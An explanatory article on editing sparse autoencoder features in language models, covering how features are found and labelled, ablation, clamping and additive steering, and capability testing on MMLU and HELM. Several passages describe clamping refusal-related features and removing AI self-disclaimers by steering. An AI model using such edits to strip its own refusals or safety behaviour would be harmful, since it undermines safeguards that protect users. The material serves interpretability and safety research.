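# Removing and strengthening sparse autoencoder features in language models, and what it costs in capability

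## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as one of its features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of many simple parts called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and a person can often recognise what activates one, such as a mention of a particular bridge, a bug in a program, or text in Chinese. Researchers began to apply SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023, at first to understand the models. They soon also began to remove or strengthen features while a model runs, which changes its behaviour, sometimes including behaviour they did not intend to change.

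### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small open models for which *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released sparse autoencoders (SAEs), has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input and adds its own result to it. Halfway through the model, the residual stream is the sum of what all the earlier layers have added, and the later layers start from that sum, so an edit made there can affect all of them. The numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text are called activations.

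Most of the individual numbers in an activation vector, or neurons in a layer, do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. On this view, the further the vector extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

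A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions exactly perpendicular to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks trained on artificial data to study when networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition works when few features are present at a time. It also causes interference, because nearly perpendicular directions overlap a little, so a change along one slightly changes the values along others.

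It is unsettled whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues left the question open. The case for editing features requires only that the description be good enough to guide edits.

### Encoder, decoder and training

An SAE is an attempt to undo the crowding. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature, the feature's activation:

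f_i(x) = ReLU(W_enc,i · x + b_i)

W_enc,i is a list of weights that belongs to feature i. Its dot product with x measures how well x matches the feature, b_i is a constant offset, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whatever is left:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights on a large store of recorded activations so as to make the following quantity small on average:

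‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The squared distance measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The sum penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so training favours reconstructions with few active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, uses this version. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

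This objective does not measure how the language model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues counted that as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. It is also a risk for anyone who plans to edit features, because training has not selected them for clean effects.

In a small example, the activation is x = (1.8, 2.4) and three features have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is exactly 3 times the third direction, so a good encoder would activate only that feature. If each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction and all offsets are zero, the dot products are 1.8, 2.4 and 3. All three features fire, and the decoder returns (3.6, 4.8), twice the original. Changing every offset to −2.4 stops the first two features from firing, but it also reduces the third from 3 to 0.6, so the reconstruction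 is only a fifth of the original.

Later designs replace ReLU to escape this dilemma:

- ReLU keeps every positive value. It needs a penalty on activity during training, and that penalty tends to make activations too small.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted at OpenAI, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty at all. In the toy case k = 1 gives a perfect answer.
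- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs at Google DeepMind, sets a value to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it untouched above. Any threshold between 2.4 and 3 solves the toy case. The training penalty here counts active features and ignores their size.

### Size, and what an entry in the vector amounts to

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model in 2024. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Dead features, meaning those that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues trained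 an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and limited dead features to 7% by using a training method designed to revive them.

Few people outside those companies can run experiments on such models, so most use open collections of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Six of the seven are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Experimenters often apply an SAE trained on a base model to the assistant version, so the features they edit come from a slightly different network.

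Strictly, a feature is one entry in a vector that a particular SAE training run produced, together with a direction, rather than a concept found in the model. Training an SAE of a different size produces different features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which were more specialised. The set of features is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

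A language model can represent a concept even if the SAE has no single feature for it. For example, features for "large city, not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Removing "the feature for X" may therefore remove only part of X, or something broader than X, depending on how the particular SAE divides concepts into features.

### How features get their labels

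Training yields numbered features without names. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that automates the work. It records activations over ten million tokens of text, then shows a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature fired, with the relevant tokens marked. The model writes a short description. Using that description, a scoring model must pick out the passages on which the feature is active from a mixed set. The descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

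Paulo and colleagues found that a description written only from passages that activate a feature most strongly is often specific but fits only those passages, while one written from passages across the whole activation range can be too vague to be useful. Scores can also overstate how well a description fits. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well under an earlier method.

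Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the labels of several features fit the text that activated them. It graded about a thousand activations per feature, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the label fits the marked text exactly). The labels fit strong activations well but weak ones less well. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team chose features with straightforward interpretations, so the grades show how well labels can fit, but not how well they usually do.

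### Why a label does not predict an edit

Bricken and colleagues required that people be able to interpret both when a useful feature is active and how it affects later layers, and that the two interpretations agree. Checking that they agree takes a separate experiment. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other programming errors in several languages, but not on typos in English prose. Templeton and colleagues accepted that this showed what the feature responds to, but not how it affects the model's behaviour. They therefore forced the feature to a high value while the model was processing correct code. The model produced an error message for an error that did not exist, which agreed with the interpretation of the feature as representing code errors.

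The texts that activate a feature do not always match its effect on the output, so a label based on them is a weak guide to what editing the feature will do. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires on sentences about business competition but promotes the idea of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". To test how common such mismatches are, they strengthened features one at a time and asked a judging model which of three sets of generated text matched a given label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For Gemma 2 features in the residual stream, the judge chose correctly about 49% of the time with labels made from activating texts, and about 56% with labels made from the tokens that a feature's direction promotes.

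In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose as an explanation that some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly affect the output. They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models on both properties and found that few features score high on both. Input scores are high in the early layers, output scores are high in the late layers, and both are low in the middle layers. A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had a high input score of 0.82. Strengthening it moderately had no recognisable effect, and strengthening it a great deal made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary".

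There is also a reason in principle, which Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set out as a proof. Ordinary texts produce only certain combinations of activations. An edit may push the vector in a direction that none of those texts produced, and the recorded data then place no limit on the response: two networks could agree on every recorded example and still react to the push in opposite ways. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues examined, nearly the whole of a typical edit lay outside the recorded range. (Each group had at most eleven prompts, which makes that outcome hard to avoid, and larger samples would cover more.)

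Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Predictions based on how activations and answers vary together got the direction right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, got it right in 91–97%. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that ranked first by association barely affected the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the fact, so the percentages are the main evidence. They suggest that the effect of an edit can be predicted fairly well from the model's gradients, but not from a feature's label.

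Even the result of one edit may not settle what a feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activate it suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that the speaker is only an AI. At baseline, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature made the disclaimers disappear. At a moderate strength, the answers took on a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent.

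### Why people edit features, and what else may change

Interpretability researchers originally intervened on features to test their labels. Others intervene to change a model's behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Its developers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English without retraining. In the same report, activating another feature made a model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

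The most ambitious aim is to remove knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. Templeton and colleagues found a feature related to the production of biological weapons, and asked whether suppressing the right features could give strong assurance that a model will not help anyone build such weapons.

An edit that tests a feature's label only has to produce the expected effect, but an edit used in a product must also preserve the model's other abilities, such as writing code, doing arithmetic, and answering questions on medicine or law. The residual stream carries information for these abilities in directions that overlap with the feature's, so changing the feature can affect them too. Researchers check for this by running the edited model on tasks unrelated to the feature, including broad benchmarks such as MMLU and HELM, and comparing its scores with those of the unedited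 model.

Companies publish demonstrations and audits of their own commercial models, which cover the systems people use but often consist of selected examples. Outside researchers mostly study open models of ten billion parameters or fewer, where they can repeat an edit at many strengths and score every version. The more careful of these studies include a control, such as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's, which pushes the model equally far along random directions to separate the harm done by a particular feature from the harm that any push of that size would do. Benchmarks such as AxBench compare SAE edits with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. The newest work tries to predict the harm before making an edit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether easily computed statistics, such as the geometry of a feature's decoder direction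 and which other features fire alongside it, predict how far the side effects of strengthening it will spread.

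## How a feature is removed or strengthened, step by step

Editing a feature means adding some multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Methods differ in how they choose the multiple and which tokens they add it to. Two edits both called "strengthening feature i" can therefore change the model's computation by very different amounts.

### One edited pass through the model

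Templeton and colleagues edited features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a procedure that many later studies adapt:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE reconstructs, and take the activation vector x at a token.
2. Encode x, which gives the activations f_1, f_2 and so on.
3. Decode them into the reconstruction x̂, and compute the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
4. Replace f_i with a chosen value c, leave every other entry alone, and decode again. Call the result x̂′.
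5. Add the error back, so that x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂).
6. Pass x′ to the next layer and let the model continue as usual.

They did this at every token position. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) formally define the same procedure in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat step 5 as optional but include it in their main experiments on Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini.

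With step 5 in place, most of the procedure cancels out. The two decoded vectors x̂ and x̂′ contain the same offset b and the same contributions from all other features. They differ only in that one contains f_i d_i and the other c d_i. Substituting this into step 5 gives

x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

If c equals f_i, the activation is unchanged, however poor the reconstruction is. O'Brien and colleagues could therefore use the original model, with no SAE attached, as their baseline.

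The formula also means that an experimenter working with a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE needs only one feature's encoder weights, offset and decoder direction, plus its threshold for JumpReLU. A TopK SAE requires the whole encoder, because whether a feature stays active depends on the activations of all the others (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *AxBench*).

The value c applies only to the decoder's output. Running the encoder on x′ would not necessarily return c, because a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction are different vectors.

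### Ablation, clamping, scaling and addition

The common edits are different choices of c. Suppose the model's activation at one token is x = (2.7, 0.9, 0.1), and the SAE has a zero offset and two active features. Feature 1 has direction d1 = (1, 0, 0) and activation 2. Feature 2 has direction d2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 1. The reconstruction is 2 d1 + d2 = (2.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). At a second token, feature 1 has activation 0, while feature 2 and the error are unchanged, so x = (0.7, 0.9, 0.1).

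| Edit to feature 1 | Change to x | Result where f_1 = 2 | Result where f_1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2.7, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Zero ablation, c = 0 | −f_1 d1 | (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Mean ablation, with a mean of 0.5 | (0.5 − f_1) d1 | (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Clamping to 6 | (6 − f_1) d1 | (6.7, 0.9, 0.1) | (6.7, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Clamping to −3 | (−3 − f_1) d1 | (−2.3, 0.9, 0.1) | (−2.3, 0.9, 0.1) |
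| Scaling by 3, c = 3 f_1 | 2 f_1 d1 | (6.7, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Additive steering, α = 4 | 4 d1 | (6.7, 0.9, 0.1) | (4.7, 0.9, 0.1) |

Clamping to 6, tripling and adding 4 have the same effect on the first token and three different effects on the second. The last column matters more in a real model, because any given feature is inactive on nearly every token. Zero ablation and scaling have no effect on those tokens, so they can weaken or exaggerate a concept that is already present but cannot introduce it into a text where the SAE does not detect it. Clamping to a nonzero value and additive steering can introduce it, but they also change the activation at every token, including those where the model is computing a sum or closing a bracket.

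Mean ablation replaces the feature's activation with its average, on the reasoning that later layers normally receive some typical amount of it. For a sparse feature, this is almost the same as zero ablation. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, with a typical activation of 5, has an average activation of 0.005. The two edits differ more for features that fire on much of the text. They also differ more if the experimenter averages only over the tokens where the feature fires, because the edit then turns a sparse feature on at nearly every token.

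Clamping can also lower a feature that the experimenter meant to raise, because the factor (c − f_i) is negative whenever c is smaller than f_i. In the example, clamping feature 1 to 1 turns (2.7, 0.9, 0.1) into (1.7, 0.9, 0.1). A moderate clamp therefore weakens the feature at the tokens where the concept was most strongly present. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that avoids this, called minimum clamping, which sets c to the target or to f_i, whichever is larger. On their scale from 0 to 2, which combines how well a text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, minimum clamping averaged 0.090 and ordinary clamping 0.088. Ordinary clamping presumably lowered features too rarely to matter much there.

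Plain addition scored 0.165 in the same tests, which is harder to explain. When a feature is silent, clamping it to c is the same edit as adding c times its direction. Features are silent on most tokens, so the two methods should score about the same. The formula that Wu and colleagues print for clamping may explain the difference. It subtracts the encoder's dot product instead of the activation, which is calculated from that dot product using the offset and the threshold. The dot product is rarely zero even when the feature is silent, so if the code followed the formula literally, every clamp would have missed its target by a varying amount. This might also be related to what they call an odd trend, that small clamping factors affected the model much as large ones did.

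For additive steering, *AxBench* adds the decoder direction directly to the residual stream, but some software adds to the feature's activation and then decodes. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes this second method, following the convention of SAE-Lens, a widely used library. The method computes ReLU(f + v), where v holds the amounts to add, then decodes the result and restores the error. Positive amounts have the same effect as direct addition. With negative amounts, the ReLU stops the activation at zero, so suppression can't go further than zero ablation. Adding −4 to feature 1 in the example gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) under this convention and (−1.3, 0.9, 0.1) under direct addition.

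### Negative values and conditional edits

A ReLU encoder never produces a negative activation, but an experimenter can still set a feature's activation to a negative value before decoding, which pushes against the feature's direction. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used negative clamps to suppress knowledge of biology in two small Gemma models, clamping each feature only at tokens where it fired. This makes the edit as selective as scaling and nearly as strong as an ordinary clamp.

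Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying the activation by a negative constant instead of clamping it to a fixed negative value. With multiplication, the size of the edit depends much more on the original activation. For activations between 0.1 and 10, clamping to −20 moves the vector by 20.1 to 30 times the decoder direction, while multiplying by −20 moves it by 2.1 to 210 times. They found that clamping removed about as much knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they edited several features.

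Such a condition depends on what counts as firing. An edit that triggers on any activation above zero is selective only if inactive features have an activation of zero. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the threshold slightly above zero because they had observed that activations of exactly zero were rare. That is surprising for a sparse autoencoder, but it would make sense if they had recorded the values before the encoder applied its own threshold.

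Khoriaty and colleagues also used different features for the trigger and the edit. Their "Refusal Clamp" sets a feature labelled as related to refusal to −500 whenever any of ten selected features related to bioweapons rises above 0.05. The encoder serves as a detector here, and the vector added to the residual stream can be unrelated to what it detected.

### What ablation leaves behind

Zero ablation subtracts only the amount that the encoder assigns to the feature. Removing feature 1 from the example therefore leaves (0.7, 0.9, 0.1), which still has a component of 0.7 along d1. Of that, 0.6 comes from feature 2, whose direction partly overlaps with d1, and 0.1 comes from the restored error.

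A different operation removes the whole direction. With u as the direction scaled to length one, it computes

x′ = x − (u · x) u

which turns (2.7, 0.9, 0.1) into (0, 0.9, 0.1). Nothing remains along d1, but feature 2 has lost part of its contribution too. If feature 1 stood for France and feature 2 for Paris, ablation would remove "France" and leave the French component of "Paris" in place, whereas projection would remove both. Ablation relies on the SAE to divide the activation correctly among its features. Projection does not, but it takes something from every feature that overlaps with the direction, and it acts at every token where the activation has any component along it, whether or not the feature fires.

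"Clamping" also refers to both operations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines it as h + αv − uuᵀh, where h is the activation, v the steering vector and u that vector scaled to length one. This projects the direction out and adds a fixed amount back. The paper cites Templeton and colleagues and Wu and colleagues as earlier users of clamping, but the formulas in that earlier work replace only the feature's own contribution. In the example, a target of 6 gives (6, 0.9, 0.1) with the projecting version and (6.7, 0.9, 0.1) with the SAE version.

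Ablation can leave part of a feature's contribution in place even when no other feature overlaps with it, because ReLU SAEs tend to understate activations, an effect known as shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measured shrinkage in models trained on board games, using a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions are the right size on average. The ratio was about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. If a ratio of 0.80 applied evenly to all features, subtracting f_i d_i would remove only four fifths of the feature's true contribution. The remaining fifth would be part of the error, which step 5 adds back.

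Remnants like these may be one reason zero ablation often has little effect. When Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature for evolution and natural selection to zero on a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. Other features that carry the same knowledge could explain this just as well.

### What changes if the error is dropped

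Some experiments skip step 5 and pass the edited reconstruction on by itself. The result is then

x′ = x̂ + (c − f_i) d_i

In the example, ablating feature 1 this way gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The model also loses the error at every token it processes, including tokens where feature 1 is inactive, and this would happen even if no feature were edited. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the error can be substantial, and discarding it reduces capability separately from the edit.

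Whether the reconstruction error is restored affects what the edited model should be compared with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma 2 2B without restoring the error, so their baseline was the unedited reconstruction, x̂. They ran x̂ and the ablated x̂ through the remaining layers and subtracted one set of output scores from the other. Comparing the ablated version with the original model would have mixed the effect of removing a feature with the effect of replacing the original activation, x, with x̂. Their comparison is still not quite equivalent to an edit with the error restored, because later layers do not respond linearly and removing a feature from x̂ can have a different effect from removing it from x.

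*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses the SAE only as a source of feature directions. It encodes a batch of examples, looks for features that are active across the batch, and adds their decoder directions to the residual stream without decoding anything, to avoid the risk of introducing reconstruction error. Adding the reconstruction error back after decoding removes the same risk, so the remaining difference between the two approaches is whether the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was.

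### Units of steering strength

Researchers report the size of an edit as its steering strength, and they use at least four units for it.

- **Raw activation.** O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature related to refusal to 10 or 12, having found that the model's answers mostly began to change above 10. The best settings that Khoriaty and colleagues found were −300 for one method and −500 for the other.
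- **Multiples of the maximum.** Templeton and colleagues express clamps relative to the highest activation they saw on the SAE's training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Wu and colleagues multiplied the maximum by factors from 0.4 to 100 in their clamping tests.
- **Multiples of an average.** *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) sets a group of features related to hazards to one or two times their mean activation on true-positive cases, meaning those where a hazard was present and the system caught it.
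- **Fraction of the activation's length.** This divides the length of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, by ‖x‖. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report that subtracting one group of features from Gemma 2 9B removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average.

In the three-dimensional example, x has a length of 2.85. Removing feature 1 subtracts a vector of length 2, which is 70% of the length of x. Tripling the feature adds a vector of length 4, or 140%, and increases the length of x to 6.76. These percentages are large because the example has only two features. In a real model, a single feature usually accounts for much less of the activation.

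How far a clamp pushes depends on the length of the feature's decoder direction as well as the activation value. If the direction is half as long, a clamp to 10 pushes only half as far. Some SAEs, including the one in *Interpretability without actionability*, fix every decoder direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead count the direction's length as part of the activation, and they also rescale the model's activations before training. Activation values from different SAEs therefore can't be compared directly.

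A feature's maximum activation depends on the text used to measure it, which limits how well multiples of the maximum can be compared. The evolution feature that Farrell and colleagues studied reached 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of text about biological hazards but only 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text. The model switched to a wrong answer on the question about bats when they clamped the feature to around −20, which in magnitude is about 1.8 times the first maximum and 7.7 times the second.

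Wu and colleagues found that the source of the maximum barely affected their results, which were 0.165 with published maxima and 0.152 with maxima from their own data. They tried fourteen factors for every concept and kept the best, so if a maximum was too low, they ended up with a larger factor. Nothing makes this correction when a reader compares "five times the maximum" in two papers, so the unit is still unreliable.

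The fraction of length is the easiest unit to use across models, and it allows a fair comparison with a push in a random direction. However, it does not measure how strongly the later layers react, and two pushes of equal length can have very different effects. A sounder way to compare two studies is to ignore the strengths and compare how much capability each model lost when its edit achieved the same effect.

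Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while an edit changes only one, so the change has to be larger to compensate. When they clamped a feature to around 100 times its maximum observed value, positive or negative, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single token repeated forever.

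### Editing several features at once

When an edit covers a set of features S, the changes add up:

x′ = x + Σ_{i∈S} (c_i − f_i) d_i

Tiwari and colleagues set every c_i to zero, which subtracts the sum of f_i d_i from the activation. In the example, ablating both features leaves only the error, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Tripling both adds 4 d1 + 2 d2 = (5.2, 1.6, 0), which has a length of 5.44. The length would be 4.47 if the two directions were perpendicular. Features on a similar theme often have overlapping directions, so strengthening them together can move the activation further than strengthening perpendicular features by the same amounts.

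Changes to different features can also offset each other in the output. Tiwari and colleagues removed progressively larger sets of features that seemed to influence a true-or-false answer. The share of answers that flipped rose until the set contained about 96 features, then fell because the features added last shifted the answer in the opposite direction.

Each extra feature also adds another strength to choose, and most studies avoid the search by using one value for all features. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their two best refusal features to the same value, and suggest that this may have been a poor choice. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) combines between 100 and 1,500 features into one vector. It selects them by comparing their activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, then adds the vector with a single strength λ. With that many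 features, it is hard for a person to say what the edit changed, so it loses most of the appeal of SAE editing.

If the features belong to different layers, the edits no longer simply add. The earlier edit changes the activation that the later layer's SAE encodes, so the values f_i that this SAE computes also change.

### Which layer and which tokens

Researchers often choose a layer for convenience. O'Brien and colleagues trained their SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because the training loss was far lower there than elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected abstract features. Tiwari and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which had a published SAE and was next to the layer where the model's answer had been easiest to read off in earlier work. A decoder direction can also be used at other layers, because all layers share the residual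 stream. *Where Steering Signals Come From* takes directions from the SAE's layer and tries them at several others.

The position of an edit in the text matters because layers use attention to take in information from earlier tokens, so an edit at one token can influence everything after it. The exception is an edit after the last layer, which can change only the prediction at that position. When a model writes a long answer with the edit applied at every token, each new token comes from an edited state and becomes part of the input for the next, so small deviations can build up.

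Some experiments edit far fewer positions. Tiwari and colleagues edited only the last token position of the prompt. This was enough because they only checked whether the next word was "True" or "False". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* is about edits that stop at the end of the prompt, so the model writes its answer without further edits.

These choices also affect capability test results. A multiple-choice history question may run to several hundred tokens with its worked examples, and clamping a biology feature everywhere changes the model's activations at every token. With the condition that Farrell and colleagues used, and with the error restored, the edit has no effect at any strength unless the feature fires somewhere in the question.

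## How loss of capability is measured on MMLU, HELM and other tests

Researchers often measure how much capability a model loses from an edit by comparing the edited and unedited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. HELM, a collection of tests and measures from Stanford University, covers much that MMLU leaves out. A drop of two or three points on either one can come from the edit, the SAE itself, chance, or the way the software reads the answers.

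### What MMLU contains

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released test files contain 14,042, with at least 100 for every subject. A validation set of 1,540 questions is for choosing settings, and each subject has five more questions for use as worked examples.

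Online workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by guessing, because they lacked exam results for some subjects. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, and the smaller ones about 25%.

Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the test can't show whether an edit damaged a model that already scored near that level. For models that score higher, it helps to compare a fall in score with the model's original margin above 25%. A fall from 65% to 45% removes half of the 40 points that the model had above guessing, although it is only about a third of the raw score.

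### Probabilities or written answers

In the original MMLU method, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five worked examples and ends with the test question and the word "Answer:". The software compares the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the answer. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had each model write its answer instead, because some companies do not give outsiders access to token probabilities. Claude 3 tended to reply in complete sentences, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

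For an edited model, it matters a lot whether a test compares the probabilities of the answer letters or scores written answers. Suppose an edit makes a model put 99.2% of its probability on repeating one meaningless word, leaving 0.4% on A, 0.2% on B, and 0.1% each on C and D. Comparing the letters gives A, which counts as correct whenever A is right, even though a person using the model would see only the meaningless word. Written answers would reveal the damage, while the probabilities show that some of the knowledge is still there. An experimenter who uses probabilities can catch such cases by also reporting the total probability of the four letters, which is 0.8% here.

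Researchers can also sample several written answers to each question and count how many are correct. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which studied edits to Claude 3 Sonnet, sampled ten answers per question and attributed some of the fluctuation in its plots to this sampling. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, however, sampling would add a standard error of at most 0.13 percentage points. If the fluctuations are visible in a plot, either the study used fewer questions or they must partly reflect real changes in accuracy.

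Changing only the prompts and settings can move a score as much as many edits do. Mai and Liang's scores differed by up to 5 points from those that developers had reported. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 75.9% in their test and 79.0% in Anthropic's. For Gemini Ultra, Google reported 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with ordinary five-example prompts. An experimenter therefore has to rerun the unedited model with the same software and prompts as the edited one, because comparing the edited model with a published score could show a false loss of several points or hide a real one.

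### What HELM measures

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built HELM to test many models under the same conditions. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022) announced results for 30 models. In the underlying paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), each run combines a scenario, which is a use case such as answering questions about a story, with a model, a way of prompting it, and one or more measures. There are seven general measures:

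- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, or a similar score for tasks without a single right answer.
- Calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.
- Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as typing errors.
- Fairness concerns differences in performance between groups of people or varieties of language.
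- Bias covers stereotypes and uneven representation in the generated text.
- Toxicity covers abusive or hateful output.
- Efficiency is the time and computing power that the model needs.

HELM has since become a family of leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) includes short-answer questions about stories, real Google queries, elementary science, competition mathematics and five MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. None is biology, medicine or law, so an edit could badly damage a model's medical knowledge without lowering the HELM Lite MMLU score. Mai and Liang's separate leaderboard uses all 57 MMLU subjects.

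In late 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* listed HELM Capabilities, HELM Safety and VHELM (for models that process images) as its flagship leaderboards. Other leaderboards cover medicine, finance, Arabic and long documents. The framework also includes newer tests, such as GPQA (difficult science questions), IFEval (instructions whose completion a program can check) and WildBench (requests from real users). Stanford CRFM put HELM into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, so better support for edited models will probably have to come from outside Stanford.

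No published HELM run on a model with edited SAE features is known, although one may exist in a paper's appendix. Such a run would measure several kinds of harm that an MMLU score leaves out. An edited model might choose the same answers as before but become much too confident in them, which the calibration measure would detect. It might handle clean text but fail on text with typing errors. Strengthening a feature for anger could make the model abusive without changing its exam scores. Efficiency measures would include the extra computation needed to run the encoder and to generate any longer answers from the edited model.

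### Four conditions and a range of strengths

A sound experiment has at least four conditions, all using the same questions, prompts and token positions. The accuracies below are invented and assume an edit that does not restore the reconstruction error.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 66.0% |
| SAE inserted, no feature changed | 63.5% |
| SAE inserted, random features edited | 62.5% |
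| SAE inserted, chosen feature edited | 61.0% |

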